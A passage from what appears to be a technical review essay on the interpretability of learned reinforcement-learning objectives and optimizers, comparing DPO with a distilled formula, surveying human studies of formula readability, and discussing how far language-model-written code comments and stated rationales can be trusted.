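1. Both terms in the square brackets are zero or positive, so the minus sign makes the top of the fraction zero or negative.
2. The inner minimum includes −0.53, so it can't be higher than that. The clutter after it, |(−0.80)²| / |0.50|, is just 1.28, and −0.53/1.28 is −0.41. The outer minimum can only lower this, so D is always −0.41 or less.
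3. A number that is zero or negative, divided by a negative number, is never negative. The first condition holds.
4. At r = 1, log r is zero, so the top is zero and the penalty is zero.
5. Close to r = 1, the top is about −1.98(log r)², and D doesn't change with r. The penalty therefore has the shape of a parabola at its lowest point, which is flat.

The formula passes, but this is not obvious at a glance. The work also shows that the formula simplifies when the advantage is between 0 and about 2.3 and the ratio is above 0.47. In that range D is always −0.41, so the penalty does not depend on the advantage, and for small changes in the policy it is roughly 4.8(log r)².

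The formula that Goldie and colleagues distilled after training on MinAtar fails the check. It is zero at r = 1, but its slope there is A/max(1.74, A), or 0.57 for an advantage of 1. At r = 0.9 with the same advantage, the penalty is about −0.055. The slope of the whole objective at r = 1 is A minus the penalty's slope. This difference has the same sign as A, so the first step still goes in the right direction, although it is smaller than it should be. That may be why the agents still learned.

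### Using the formulas

Once simplified, the automatic formula can be compared with DPO. The table gives the slope of the objective, and a positive slope means that training raises the action's probability.

| Advantage | Ratio | Slope with DPO | Slope with automatic formula (Ant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
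| −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Both formulas have rollback for negative advantages. When the advantage is positive, DPO never pushes the action's probability back down. The automatic formula does so once the ratio reaches about 1.13 if the advantage is 1, but never does so if the advantage is above about 2.4.

The two formulas came from separately trained networks, so the table can't show which is the better copy. But it casts doubt on the explanation for DPO's success, because each formula performed about as well as its own teacher, yet only one has "cautious optimism". Lu and colleagues tested DPO only as a whole, so their account of why it works is plausible but not established. Removing one feature at a time would be easy, because DPO has a separate line for each sign of the advantage and either line could be swapped for PPO's.

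DPO is also easier to repair. If someone wants rollback to begin at a ratio of 0.8 for an advantage of −1, instead of DPO's 0.56, they can solve for β using the condition for zero slope, tanh²(A log r / β) = r. This gives a β of about 0.15 in place of 0.6, and the change doesn't affect positive advantages. In the automatic formula, the obvious constant to adjust is 1.28, but changing it affects positive advantages too. A reader who had simplified D could adjust the 0.50 next to A instead, but would need the whole analysis above to know that.

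Some of this difficulty comes from how the formula is written. Computer algebra could combine the constants, and a person could rewrite D as separate cases. But simplification wouldn't supply names such as "rollback", which Lu and colleagues connect to an earlier, hand-designed variant of PPO. They could recognize the feature partly because it already had a name.

### What readers can follow

Most researchers judge a formula's readability by counting its nodes. *GESR* (2026), which describes a new search method, still measures the complexity of its results this way. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) argues that size does not reflect what an equation means. A few studies have tested formulas on people.

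Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 25 formulas for ten seconds each to 20 people who had or were pursuing graduate degrees. After each one, the participants wrote it down from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

| Formula | Size | Median difficulty | Correct, of 20 |
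|---|---|---|---|
| x/(y − 1) | 5 | 0.13 | 18 |
| √(log y)/y | 5 | 0.30 | 16 |
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 11 | 0.38 | 12 |
| tx/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 0.2e^(−2x)/(z + x) − √y/(ux) | 17 | 0.88 | 0 |
| tx + uy + zy + xu + tz | 19 | 0.64 | 2 |

The number of operators alone explained about 80% of the variation in the ratings, so simple counts are useful. But formulas of the same size could differ a lot, and the regular sum at the bottom seemed easier than a shorter formula with an exponential and a root. The task mainly tested memory, and someone can copy a formula correctly without knowing how it behaves.

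Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, came closer to testing understanding. They asked 334 people to estimate a formula's output or pick its graph, and to say, for example, whether it could become negative as one variable changed. They combined accuracy with the respondents' confidence and fitted a score out of 100:

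79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

A nesting is one non-arithmetic operation directly inside another. By this score, x + y + z gets 77 and sin(cos x) gets 66, although the second formula has fewer nodes. The survey's formulas didn't include tanh or logarithms, but the result suggests that a formula beginning with tanh(tanh²(log r)) would be particularly hard to understand. The score explained only about half the variation in the answers, and the survey's formulas were random, so they had no purpose for a reader to discover.

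For programs, the length of the calculation may matter more than the length of the code. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks by hand, then predict the effect of a small change in the input. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. That number depends on the input, and in one example tree it is 17 for one input and 32 for another. This favors formulas like DPO, where a reader who knows the sign of the advantage can ignore half of the definition.

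Testing readers' understanding of a formula is safer than asking them whether it seems clear. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how well people could predict a model's behavior after seeing different kinds of explanation. One kind was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve their predictions.

No published study appears to have tested readers on distilled optimizers or loss functions, so claims that these formulas are interpretable rest on the researchers' judgment. The existing studies test only prediction, mostly with people who had no stake in the formula. A better test would give reinforcement learning researchers either DPO or the automatic formula and ask them at what ratio rollback begins and how they would change that ratio.

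### Analyzing the network directly

People can also learn how a network works without fitting a formula to it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent optimizers on four small problems: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a standard two-variable test function), and two classification tasks. Each optimizer received only the current gradient as input. Each beat carefully tuned versions of momentum, RMSProp and Adam on the problem it was trained on, and the researchers wanted to know how.

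They had two main tools. One was a graph of the update against the gradient, with the network's memory held fixed. Known techniques are easy to recognize in such a graph:

| Technique | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | a straight line, with the learning rate as its slope |
| Clipping | the line levels off for large gradients |
| Momentum | the whole curve shifts up or down |
| RMSProp | the slope changes |

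The other tool was linear approximation. With a steady input, the memory settles at a fixed point, a state that the network no longer changes. Near that point, the network behaves almost like a linear system, which splits into independent parts of the form

vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + αg + constant

This is momentum with a decay of β. In most cases, one or two of these parts seemed to do nearly all the work.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum and clipping in the optimizers, and learning-rate schedules in two of the four. The schedules arose because the memory drifted toward its fixed point even when the gradient was zero, and the slope of the graph changed as it drifted. Zheng and colleagues' LSTMs may have kept track of elapsed time in the same way. The optimizers also lowered their learning rate after large gradients, as RMSProp does, but through a mechanism the researchers considered new.

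This approach reveals more about the network's computation than a formula fitted to its outputs, and it can handle a long memory. It is less useful for repairing a network, since someone who knows that the network clips gradients still doesn't know which weights to change. It also depends on recognizing familiar techniques. The researchers found that one optimizer used different learning rates for different layers, but they warn that it may have been responding to something else that varied between layers. They also say they lack an overall picture of how the mechanisms fit together, and suggest symbolic regression as one way to get it. The two approaches could work well together, with direct analysis identifying the few quantities that the memory stores and symbolic regression using them as inputs.

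### When an approximate formula misleads

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining black boxes afterward and urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. An explanation that always agreed with the original model would make that model unnecessary. If it agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and readers usually can't tell which cases those are.

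The objection applies in full when a formula only describes a network that stays in use. A bank that ran a neural network but showed its customers a distilled formula could give some of them a false reason for a refusal. The objection also applies to direct analysis, because a linear approximation is reliable only near the fixed point.

A formula that replaces the network no longer has to explain anything else. DPO, for example, is a misleading description of LPO's rollback, which can start later in the formula than in the network. But when DPO is used as the algorithm, it can't be unfaithful, since the formula is what runs. Using DPO this way follows Rudin's advice, with the network serving only as a way to find the formula.

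This reply has limits. Replacing the network makes earlier tests of it less relevant. The collider formula, for example, raised only about 75% of its teacher's false alarms, so physicists who had studied those alarms would have to start again. Most replacements also cover only one component. An agent trained with DPO is still a neural network, so knowing the loss function exactly doesn't explain what the agent has learned. A formula can also be what the system actually uses and still be unreadable, as the automatic one nearly is.

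### Algorithms that come with explanations

Language models can now write a new algorithm as code, with named variables, comments and a stated reason for each choice. Goldie and colleagues rate this code as more interpretable than distilled formulas, whose many constants can make them hard to understand. The rating is their own judgment, but it is easy to agree with after reading the code and the formulas.

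Writing code directly may make distillation unnecessary for someone who only wants a new, readable algorithm, because there is no network to decode. It doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing network such as DiscoRL's, since the new code has no connection to that network's computation. Distillation is also still useful when a network has learned something that nobody thought to put in a program.

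The model's stated reasons need more caution than its code. In a sample conversation from Goldie and colleagues, o3-mini proposed a series of drift functions and gave equally confident reasons for each. Three of them scored 0.975, 0.941 and 0.630. In every case, the model listed among its reasons that the penalty was never negative and was flat at r = 1. The prompt required those properties, so they can't explain why one proposal did so much better than another.

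The code of the weakest proposal suggests a better explanation. Its penalty is

|A| × (1 − exp(−((r − 1)/0.2)⁴))

which has almost completely leveled off by r = 1.4. Beyond that point, it no longer restrains the policy. The model had described the design as a way "to enforce smooth behavior".

Comments can also be accurate but omit what matters. The best proposal for MinAtar multiplies a positive factor by the advantage and replaces negative results with zero. The comment on that line correctly mentions enforcing non-negativity, but not that the line also removes the penalty for every action with a negative advantage, where LPO and DPO have rollback.

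A model's comments sometimes conflict with its prompt. In an optimizer for the recurrent version of OPEN, the model labeled one running average "fast" and another "slow", which is the reverse of the prompt's definition. The mistake may be in the prompt, because the prompt's example code fits the model's labels, but the comments alone aren't enough to tell.

Researchers can check automatically whether an explanation matches a formula. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) had one copy of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, explain a PySR formula in words. A second copy tried to rebuild the formula from the explanation alone. If the two formulas gave different outputs, the first copy wrote a more detailed explanation, with up to five levels of detail. The method succeeded in 84% of 250 runs, ranging from 62% for the hardest dataset to 100% for the formula x₁ × x₂. Larger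 formulas needed only slightly more detail, with a correlation of 0.28 between node count and the level required.

Passing this test is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds. The rebuilt formula had to match the original closely at 200 random points, which is hardly possible unless the explanation includes the constants. Some explanations may therefore just be the formula written out in words. Mayrhuber and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people. The method also succeeded in 90% of runs on a dataset where the formulas explained as little as 12% of the variation, so an explanation can describe a formula correctly even when the formula is a poor model.

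Testing an explanation of why an algorithm succeeds requires an experiment. If a model's output attributes the success of its code to one feature, a researcher can remove that feature, train new agents and see whether their returns fall. This is easy to set up when the code is readable, and the same test would work for the features that people identified in DPO.
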